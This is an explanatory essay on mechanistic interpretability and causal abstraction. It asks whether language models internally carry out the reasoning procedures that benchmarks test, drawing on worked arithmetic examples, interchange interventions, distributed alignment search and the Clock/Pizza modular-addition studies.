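# Whether language models internally carry out the reasoning that benchmarks test

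## What do reasoning tests observe, and what do circuit studies observe?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Researchers usually judge how well a model reasons by asking it questions (sums, logic puzzles, questions that require combining two facts) and counting the right answers. A reasoning battery is a set of such questions scored only by the model's outputs, and a benchmark is a published battery. Mechanistic interpretability, a separate line of research, studies the computation inside the network between question and answer, often by altering part of that computation and measuring what changes.

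Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues observe in *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that there are many benchmarks for reasoning but limited knowledge of the mechanisms behind the answers. They also find little consensus in AI, philosophy or neuroscience on what reasoning is. Their working list includes deduction, arithmetic, analogy, spatial reasoning and noticing gaps in one's own knowledge. An argument over whether a model "really reasons" can therefore stall over what the word means. It is easier to make progress by asking whether the model follows one specific procedure to get from the question to the answer.

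### Function, procedure and realisation

A child at school works out 36 + 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which gives 95. Someone with a printed table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 looks up row 36, column 59 and also finds 95. Both compute the same function, meaning the assignment of an answer to each question, but they follow different procedures, meaning ordered sets of steps with intermediate results. The child's procedure produces an intermediate result, the carried 1, that looking up the answer does not.

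If neither person makes mistakes, they will give the same answers to every sum in this range, so their answers can't tell us who is using the table. The sum 136 + 59 can tell them apart, because carrying still works but the table has no row for it. Interfering with the calculation can also tell them apart. If we change the carried 1 to a 0 partway through 36 + 59, the child writes 85 instead of 95, whereas the person with the table has no carry to change.

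The neuroscientist David Marr built his book *Vision* (1982) on a distinction of this kind, which he explained with a supermarket cash register. The level of computational theory covers what the register computes and why. The register adds, because addition is the operation that fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register represents numbers and the steps it uses to combine them. The level of hardware implementation covers the wires and transistors. Marr remarks that a child who carries digits may be using the same algorithm as the register, even though the two are made of quite different material.

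These levels constrain one another only loosely. Several algorithms can perform addition, and one algorithm can run on many kinds of machine (Marr's example is a computer made of wooden construction toys that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe). Representation and algorithm are more closely linked. Carrying requires a place-value notation, such as decimal, and has no obvious meaning for XXXVI + LIX. Nobody chose how a language model represents the number 36 internally. That representation emerged in training, so a researcher who searches for a carried 1 may be searching for a step that it doesn't require.

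At the hardware level, a language model is arithmetic on chips, but the chips are of little interest to anyone studying reasoning. An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels. It included a level between algorithm and hardware at which an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms", and interpretability researchers work at about that level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's three levels to language models and locates implementation in the network's weights and units. A model, then, realises a procedure when its internal states and the causal links between them correspond to the steps of that procedure, and still correspond when someone intervenes on them.

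Testing a model on every possible question can still leave its procedure unknown. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 small, an early, small language model, that was further trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. Only 1,000 such questions exist, so a tester could check every one. But the tester would have to look inside the network to learn whether a given layer holds the three separate numbers, their total, or a partial sum, and which two numbers any partial sum combines.

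### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all of the models at issue are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens: words, fragments of words, and special characters. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position instead of replacing it. The running total at a position is the residual stream, a picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, developed for the analysis of these models. If h stands for the residual stream on entering a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

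h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention part has several heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at that position and at each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value receives, and the head adds the weighted mix of values to the current position. Information about the 36 and the 59 can therefore reach the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce an answer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It projects the vector onto a much larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back into the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as mostly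 routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving stored facts.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one token. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. The new token is added to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next one.

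The residual stream is a sum, so researchers can write the final vector as the initial token vector plus the contribution of each attention head and each MLP. They can then remove or replace one contribution, either holding the other components' outputs fixed or letting them change in response. The architecture also limits where a reasoning step can occur. If a model answers 36 + 59 without writing out its working, it has a fixed number of layers in which to form the first token of its answer, and any carry exists only in its activations. A model that writes out its working first can put the carry in the text, where later forward passes can use it.

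### Features, superposition and circuits

The numbers in a residual stream have no labels, and researchers usually can't find a single neuron that stands for one concept, such as "carry the 1". Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations (the numbers the network computes while it runs) that they take to stand for one concept each. Barez and colleagues expect a feature's activity to predict the presence of its concept, and expect changing the feature to change the behaviour that goes with that concept. The notion of a feature is not fully settled. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who use features to study one of Anthropic's models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, call it "fuzzy".

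The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts directions that overlap slightly. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold five directions spaced 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, it scores 1 along its own direction, about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, and less than zero along the other two. A threshold of 0.5 therefore always picks out the right feature. But if two features 144 degrees apart are both active at that strength, each scores only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them scores 0.62. The threshold then misses both active features and wrongly detects the inactive one. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active together, but causes interference when many are.

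Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, and the methods that extract features from activations can return interpretable ones where no superposition exists. Some representations also don't seem to be single directions. A list of extracted features is therefore a hypothesis about which features the model uses, and it needs testing.

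To identify the procedure a model uses, researchers need to know how its features and components affect each other. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads, MLPs or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. Some studies look for a circuit that reproduces a capability across a set of questions, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. Others trace how features contribute to the answer to a single prompt, and draw the result as an attribution graph. A circuit traced for one prompt may not apply to a similar one. For example, a model may use different circuits for 36 + 59 and 36 + 41, because only the first sum requires carrying.

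### Outputs, probes and interventions

A battery of tests records outputs, which can give some evidence about the procedure that produced them. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, and Marr reports that experiments on human perception were the main evidence that led him and Poggio to give up their first account of how the brain matches the images from two eyes. Language models' errors can also be informative. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Counting one by one is no harder for 29 than for 30, so GPT-4 was not simply counting. Such behaviour can be strong evidence against a proposed procedure, but it is much weaker evidence for one, because other procedures may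 produce the same successes and failures. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since in arithmetic a model might carry correctly and then get the final digit wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much studying a model's internals can reveal about its algorithms. Ku and colleagues assign the study of algorithms largely to behavioural methods borrowed from psychology, and list interventions on activations under implementation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) holds that recent interpretability methods reach representations and algorithms as well. This seems the better description for questions like the one about the carried 1, provided that the study names in advance the variable it is looking for. A map of active units that links them to no variable does not show what procedure the model follows.

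Of the two ways to study a model's internals, probing takes less work. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the sum in the prompt involves a carry. If it succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain enough information to work out the carry. But the probe may be what works it out, since both numbers are in the prompt and a powerful enough probe could add them. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using the simplest probe that will do and comparing it with probes trained on random representations.

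Even a perfect and very simple probe doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a network that adds three digits and is small enough to check by hand. It has three internal units, labelled A, B and C here. Unit A holds the sum of the first two digits, B holds the sum of all three, and C holds the third digit. The output copies B and ignores the other two. If the digits are 1, 2 and 3, then A holds 3, B holds 6, C holds 3, and the network outputs 6. A probe on A recovers the sum of the first two digits for every input, and a probe on C recovers the third digit. Someone with only these probe results could easily conclude that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third.

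An intervention exposes the mistake. Suppose we run the same network on 4, 5 and 6, where unit A holds 9, and copy that 9 into A during the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the network added the third digit to A, it would now output 12, but it still outputs 6. Copying B's value from the other run instead changes the output to 15. The network contains the partial sum but doesn't use it to produce the answer. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. It tests a hypothesis better than damaging a unit does, because the hypothesis predicts a particular wrong answer. Damaging any component that helps a model recognise digits would make it get 36 + 59 wrong. If changing one supposed carry made the model answer 85, and the same kind of change had the expected effect on other sums, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses the carry.

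Interventions also have limits. If researchers erase some information and the answer stays the same, this does not prove that the model wasn't using the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere or have another route to the result. If the answer does change, this shows that it depends on the altered state, but as Barez and colleagues point out, that is a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism. Anyone who can send a model questions can run a set of reasoning tests, but probes and interventions require its activations. The companies behind many leading models do not release the weights that outsiders would need to obtain the activations.

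When a model answers correctly, are the steps of the procedure present inside it, with the same order and dependencies? For 36 + 59, this means asking whether something in the network acts as the carried 1, whether the network computes it from the units digits before settling the tens digit, and whether the answer 95 depends on it. The same question applies to a logical deduction, or to a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which a model might answer by first working out the state or by recalling a sentence it has seen.

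## What would it mean for a circuit to realise a reasoning procedure?

A procedure for adding three numbers has a few named quantities, while a language model has thousands of unlabelled activations at every layer. To say that the model realises the procedure is to claim that its activations can be translated into those quantities, and that the translation stays correct when the activations change. The theory of causal abstraction makes this claim precise. It treats the network and the procedure as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules that determine each variable's value from the values of others, and it defines when the procedure accurately summarises the network.

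### Two procedures for the same sum

Suppose the task is to add a, b and c. A left-first procedure computes s = a + b and then s + c, while a right-first procedure computes t = b + c and then a + t. Both give the same answer for every input, so input-output tests can't distinguish them, but changing an intermediate result can.

The base run has the input (2, 3, 4), so s is 5, t is 7 and the answer is 9. The source run has the input (6, 1, 5), so s is 7 and t is 6. Copying the source value of s into the base run of the left-first procedure changes the output to 7 + 4 = 11. Copying the source value of t into the base run of the right-first procedure changes the output to 2 + 6 = 8.

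An interchange intervention makes the same swap in a network that adds three numbers correctly, at a site (some group of activations) that the researcher suspects of holding s. The left-first procedure predicts an output of 11. An output of 8 would suggest that the site holds t. If the output stays at 9, the answer doesn't depend on whatever changed at the site. If it becomes 12, the site probably carries the complete sum of the source run. The researcher has to choose pairs of runs for which the two procedures predict different outputs. With (6, 1, 8) as the source, s is 7 and t is 9, so both procedures predict 11. This happens whenever a and c change by the same amount between the two runs.

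Different procedures can also solve larger tasks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two detect duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva hard-coded each procedure into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

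### The condition that defines realisation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition as an equation. Let N be the network, P the procedure, and τ (tau) the map that translates activations into values of the procedure's variables. Write N(x, i) for the state of the network when it runs on input x under an intervention i, and P(x, i) for the corresponding state of the procedure. P is an abstraction of N under τ if, for every input x and every intervention i on the activations that τ covers,

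τ(N(x, i)) = P(τ(x), τ(i)).

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it, and then translate the result, while on the right we translate the input and the intervention first and then run the procedure. Mathematicians draw this condition as a square, with the network's computation along the top, the procedure's along the bottom, and τ down both sides. The square commutes if both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right give the same value. In the example, i overwrites the site with its contents from the run on (6, 1, 5), and τ translates this into "set s to 7". Both routes should give 11. The equation also has to hold without an intervention, in which case the site translates to 5 and the output to 9.

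If the equation holds for the left-first procedure, the network shares three things with it. The first is the intermediate value, because the site's contents translate to a + b on every input. The second is the order of the steps. If we change the 2 to a 6 early in the base run, the site has to change from 5 to 9 before the output changes from 9 to 13. The third is counterfactual dependence, meaning that changing the value at the site would change the output as it would in the procedure. For any value of s that we put there, the output is s + c.

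The equation doesn't specify where in the network the site is or require one neuron per variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation ("same" or "different"). The variable "the first pair is the same" corresponds to two hidden units having equal values, so neither unit holds it alone. An entire later layer corresponds to nothing in the procedure.

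The network can also have connections that the procedure lacks. Geiger and colleagues (2021) note that the site for s may depend on c, and even correlate with it, as long as the output doesn't depend on the information about c at that site. A dense network can therefore realise a procedure whose steps have very few links between them.

### Counting successful swaps

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation for every intervention, so researchers measure how often they do. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the procedure predicts:

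IIA = (swaps where the network's output equals the procedure's output) / (all swaps).

To measure the IIA for s, we could draw 100 pairs of inputs at random, with each number between 0 and 9, and make the same swap in the network and in the left-first procedure. If the outputs agree in 93 cases, the IIA is 93%. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the procedure exactly abstracts the network if the IIA is 100%, and approximately abstracts it below that, to the degree given by the IIA. But a perfect score on 100 swaps wouldn't establish an exact match, since there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them.

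The score should also be compared with a baseline. In about 7 of 100 random pairs, the source value of s equals the base value, so the procedure predicts no change. A site that has no effect on the answer would therefore score about 7%. The left-first and right-first procedures also make the same prediction for about 7 pairs in 100, so a network that perfectly realised the left-first procedure would score about 7% for the right-first one at the same site. On a task with only two possible answers, the baseline can be around 50%, and an IIA of 60% is then little evidence that the network realises the procedure.

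An average can hide a pattern in the failures. The seven failures in our example might be scattered at random, or they might come mostly from the roughly 6% of source runs where s is 16 or more. If they come mostly from those runs, the network may realise the left-first procedure for smaller sums and do something else for large ones. A more complicated procedure, with an exception for large sums, would then fit the network better. Geiger and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest that the simpler procedure may still explain more. It lets us describe a wrong answer as a mistake, for example by saying that the network represented two different objects as the same. If every exception were written into the procedure, no answer would count as a mistake.

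Partial matches are common on harder tasks. Geiger and colleagues (2021) tested networks on pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. A logical procedure does this by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, and so on up to the full sentences. A classifier based on BERT, an early transformer, answered 88% of the questions correctly, and swaps showed that it partly realised this procedure. An older type of network answered only 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

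### How distributed alignment search finds the map

So far the researcher has known which site to test, but in practice she has to find it. The obvious approach of testing one group of neurons after another can miss a variable that is there. Geiger and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units, h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Its output is correct for all four inputs.

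Suppose we guess that h₁ holds p. We take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. If the guess is right, copying h₁ from the source run into the base run should turn the answer from false to true. After the copy, h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94, so their sum is 1.54, which is below the threshold of 1.8, and the answer stays false. The copy fails because the two hidden values are p and q rotated by 20 degrees, which spreads p over both neurons. If we rotate them back, the first coordinate is p and the second is q. We can then replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, rotate forward again, and get a sum of about 1.88, so the answer becomes true.

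Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer, a position in the text, and the number k of dimensions the variable may occupy. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation R of the activation vector there. For each pair of inputs, it rotates both vectors, replaces the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its run. It then compares the output with the one the procedure predicts, and adjusts R to make the predicted output more likely, using gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. The network's weights stay fixed. Finally, the researcher measures the IIA on pairs the search has not used.

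Choosing the size k takes some extra work. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each of several sizes and keeps the best, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends DAS to learn the size during the search.

Geiger and colleagues used DAS to reach an IIA of 100% for a network trained to compare two pairs of objects. The procedure first checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. They also reached 100% for a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. In that case, the variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal".

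On closer inspection, the supposed entailment variable in the language model consisted of two separate representations, one for each word. Copying both words from another run has the same effect as copying the relation between them, so the swap succeeds even though the model has not yet worked out the relation at that site. In the other network, the researchers could not break down the verdict on a pair into representations of its two members. The same ambiguity affects the three-number example. A site that stores a and b side by side, without adding them, also gives 11 after the swap, because 6 + 1 + 4 = 11. To test for this, we would look for a part of the site that carries only a. If copying that part changes the output to 6 + 3 + 4 = 13, the site still holds the two numbers separately. This matters for claims about reasoning because a model can hold the premises of an inference without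 having drawn the conclusion.

### Does everything realise every procedure?

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a more basic objection to talk of realisation. They argued that almost every physical system implements every finite computation (Shagrir, *Computation, implementation, cognition*). Their target was a simple account of implementation, which *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out. On this account, a system implements a computation if we can map its physical states to computational states so that the physical changes mirror the computational steps. Such a map is easy to make. Suppose a computation passes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four different temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures A and the second and fourth B, the rock implements the computation on this account.

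Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that implementing a computation requires much more than this. The system has to make the right transitions from every state of the computation, including those it never entered. The labels on the rock don't specify what would have happened from a different starting state. Chalmers also requires that, if the computational state has several components, each corresponds to its own part of the system, and the parts affect one another as the components do.

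Despite this reply, Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, still defends a weaker claim, that over a finite period every open physical system implements the trace of a computation, meaning the sequence of states it goes through in one run. A trace is not enough to answer our question, because a record of one sum, 2 + 3 + 4, fits both the left-first and the right-first procedure. We want to know what the network would have answered if s had been 7, which an interchange intervention tests.

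One might expect causal abstraction to be safe from the objection, since it has Chalmers's requirement built in. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it isn't safe if the map can take any form. DAS allows only rotations. If we allow any reversible function instead, then every algorithm is an abstraction of every network, under five assumptions:

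- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in their proper order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

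Most of these assumptions are mild. For instance, Sutter and colleagues show that the one about different inputs almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

In outline, the result holds because the map itself can do the computation we attribute to the network. Each input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input (2, 3, 4) from them, compute s = 5, and output the 5 as a coordinate supposedly found in the network. When we replace the 5 with a 7, the map has to translate the change back into activations, and these can be ones that make the network output 11. Another map could do the same for t.

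Their experiments show that such maps can be found in practice. They used reversible neural networks as maps and tried them on untrained models. When the task was to compare two pairs of objects, a small network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80%. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences that introduce two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then continue "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed procedure first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the name. With a sufficiently complex map, the IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Yet even after full training, only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. A model that can't do a task does not contain a working procedure for it, so the map must have supplied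 the missing steps.

The experiments also show that such maps can be hard to learn. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the learned map failed on the test sentences. For one proposed procedure in the object-comparison task, which copies the first object before computing the answer, the IIA stayed near 50% even with complex maps. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that it will work on new ones.

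### Which maps should count?

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. This restriction rests on the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions, or as linear subspaces with a few dimensions. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while a complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training. This difference is a good reason to prefer linear maps, although Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

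A linear restriction might also hide real structure. Small recurrent networks sometimes store sequences in clearly non-linear ways, and a search limited to rotations would miss variables stored like this. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, but this may partly reflect the search methods researchers use. Sutter and colleagues consider a linear map sensible when there is reason to expect linear representations. Otherwise, they say, the researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had already debated this trade-off for probes without settling it.

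Another possible restriction is to require that the map generalise. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and its consequence that, in a minimal sense, every network implements every algorithm, but they argue that we want more from an explanation. For example, if a model really compares a price with two limits, the same internal variables should predict its answers when the price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how models behave on such variants. A map that relies on peculiarities of its training examples is unlikely to pass this test.

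If every network realises every procedure, we learn nothing about a model from the claim that it realises one. To make a useful claim, we therefore have to specify which maps we allow. Whether this restriction belongs in the definition of realisation or in the standard for a good explanation is partly a matter of wording.

Requiring the map to be linear isn't enough either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a false version of the carried 1 using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model that gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable in it, but the swaps began to work when the researchers let the map also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions. In a typical test, the model adds 27 and 64, which requires a carry, and the swap brings in the "no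 carry" value from 18 + 11. The correct sum is 91, but swapping a true carry variable should make the model answer 81.

The map had joined two unrelated directions in the activations. One separates sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and moving along the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. When the team plotted the two dimensions, these directions appeared as diagonals at right angles to each other. The map turned a difference along the first into a change along the second. The team could even use the carry direction to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which would make no sense if it really controlled a carry.

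They also removed both dimensions from the model. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model could therefore add almost as well without the supposed carry. As with any removal, this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use these dimensions, and Llama may still have a carry variable elsewhere. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching the procedure under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. They prove a similar result for pure rotations, under stricter conditions.

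### A scale of claims

"The model realises the procedure" can therefore express claims of very different strength. The scale below orders them from weakest to strongest, using the left-first procedure as the example.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | The network answers a + b + c correctly | Which procedure produces the answers |
| Decodable intermediate values | A simple probe reads a + b from the activations on new inputs | Whether the answer depends on that value |
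| Causally used values | Swapping the value changes the output as predicted, and removing it disrupts normal answers | How the network computes the value, and what it does with it afterwards |
| Whole procedure | Every variable passes these tests, alone and in combination, and each has the right causes and effects | Whether the result holds for other kinds of input |
| Whole procedure across a stated range of inputs | The results hold on new inputs from a range that the researcher named in advance | Inputs outside the range, and rival procedures that nobody has tested |

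Even if we know that a circuit causally uses these values, repeating the same swap isn't enough to show that it follows the whole left-first procedure. We would also have to show that changing a or b affects the output through s, and that s and c combine correctly when they come from different runs. For example, if we take s = 7 from the run on (6, 1, 5) and c = 9 from the run on (1, 1, 9), and put both into the base run on (2, 3, 4), the output should be 16. Even then, another procedure might pass the same tests, as experiments on small networks have shown.

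A claim at the top of the scale should be specific enough that someone else could prove it wrong. For example, researchers might claim that for all triples of numbers from 0 to 9, a certain model adds the first two numbers by layer 12 and adds the third afterwards. They would also report the class of maps, the IIA on new pairs alongside the 7% baseline, and how much accuracy falls when they remove the variable. The claim would still hold if the model used a different method for numbers above 9, because it covers only numbers from 0 to 9.

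## Why can a model pass a reasoning battery without using the procedure it tests?

To show that a model carries the 1, or adds the first two numbers before the third, a researcher needs evidence from inside the model. Most published claims about reasoning nevertheless rest on test scores, and a high score on a well-made battery does look like evidence that the model works through the questions as the designers intended. The argument against reading a score this way has four steps:

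1. A battery contains only some of the questions that the procedure can answer.
2. Many procedures agree on those questions and disagree on others.
3. Some procedures agree on every possible question.
4. A score depends only on the answers, so it can't favour one procedure over another that gives the same answers.

### How much a score rules out

A slightly faulty procedure for adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 can still pass a short test. Suppose it works from right to left, as taught in school, but carries from the tens column only when the two tens digits add up to 10 or more, without counting any 1 carried from the units. It gets 36 + 59 right. For 45 + 57, it writes the 2 and carries the 1, so the tens column adds up to 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. It then writes the 0 but carries nothing, because 4 + 5 is only 9, and gives 02 instead of 102. The procedure fails whenever the tens digits add up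 to 9 and the units digits add up to 10 or more. That happens in 450 of the 10,000 possible sums, or 4.5%, so the procedure has about a 40% chance of getting 20 random sums all right.

In general, a rule that is wrong on a share e of all questions passes n random questions with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

A rule that is wrong on 1% of questions has a 0.37 probability of answering all 100 questions in a random sample correctly, and a 0.05 probability if the sample has 300. Longer batteries are therefore more likely to expose faulty rules. But a rival procedure that gives the same answer as the intended one on every question will pass a battery of any length.

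By Bayes' rule, the odds between two procedures after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that each would produce the observed score. After 100 correct answers, the odds in favour of the right procedure over the 1% rule rise by a factor of about 2.7, and after 300 by about 20. If both procedures always answer correctly, the factor is 1, so preferring one requires another reason, for example that it is simpler or that training is more likely to produce it.

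These figures also assume that the tester draws questions at random from the full range, but in practice people write them from templates or collect them from a few sources. Sums that never require a carry can't distinguish a model that carries from one that adds each column separately, no matter how many the tester uses.

### The table that holds every answer

The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme example of this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length in advance. Whenever the human types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It would pass any test made of typed questions, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, since the programmers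 had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

Nobody could build Block's machine. Even a table of sums for 30-digit numbers would need entries for about 10⁶⁰ pairs, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block accepted this, but his claim was about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be logically possible.

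The objection that a lookup table would be too large has more force here than it had against Block, because we are asking about actual models. If a model reliably adds random 30-digit numbers, it isn't looking up the sums. But this rules out only a complete table. A model might remember some answers and use rough rules for the rest, which may be enough to pass a battery of a few hundred items. It might also use a compact procedure that is always right but differs from the one the tester has in mind.

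### Two ways to add on a clock face

Trained networks can learn compact alternatives of this kind. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so 10 + 5 gives 3. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and different networks reached perfect accuracy using different methods.

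Two of these methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 450 degrees, which is 90 after a full turn, the position of 3. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates of the two points, which a transformer's attention can do. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. This method needs absolute values instead of multiplication, and MLP layers compute those easily.

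The two methods differ in the score that the network gives each candidate answer c before it picks the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The cosine that the two formulas share equals 1 for the correct answer. The Clock score is therefore the same for 10 + 5 and 8 + 7, which both make 3 on a 12-hour clock. The Pizza score is 0.26 for 10 + 5 and 0.97 for 8 + 7, because it shrinks as the two numbers get closer to opposite each other on the circle. It is zero for exact opposites, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. The midpoint of both pairs is the centre of the clock, although their sums are different.

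The Pizza network compensated for this weakness by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so two numbers that were nearly opposite on one circle were closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 91.4% with three circles, and the intact network scored 100%.

Since the answers were identical, the team needed other evidence to tell the networks apart. After they isolated a circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for 75%. They also measured how the scores responded to small changes in the internal representation of each input. The responses to the two inputs were almost identical in the Pizza network and clearly different in the Clock network. Strengthening attention in the design tended to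 shift networks from Pizza to Clock. Many networks used neither method. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the team left the other methods largely unexplained.

Clock and Pizza may not be two distinct procedures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. In both types of network, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups together single out one. Clock and Pizza can still be called different procedures if the networks share a coarse procedure but differ in the finer steps. Anyone who claims that a model uses "the same procedure"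 as a person or another model therefore has to specify how finely they are dividing the steps.

### Scores that are too generous

In real batteries, the alternatives to the intended procedure are usually cruder than the Pizza algorithm, and the simplest is memorization. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) reports that popular training collections contain more than half of one well-known language benchmark, and that methods for detecting contamination agree poorly with one another. Comparing models' scores on old and new tests gives a rough check for contamination. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although the human entrants did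 better. The models may have seen the older problems in training, but the 2025 problems may also have been harder for models without being harder for people.

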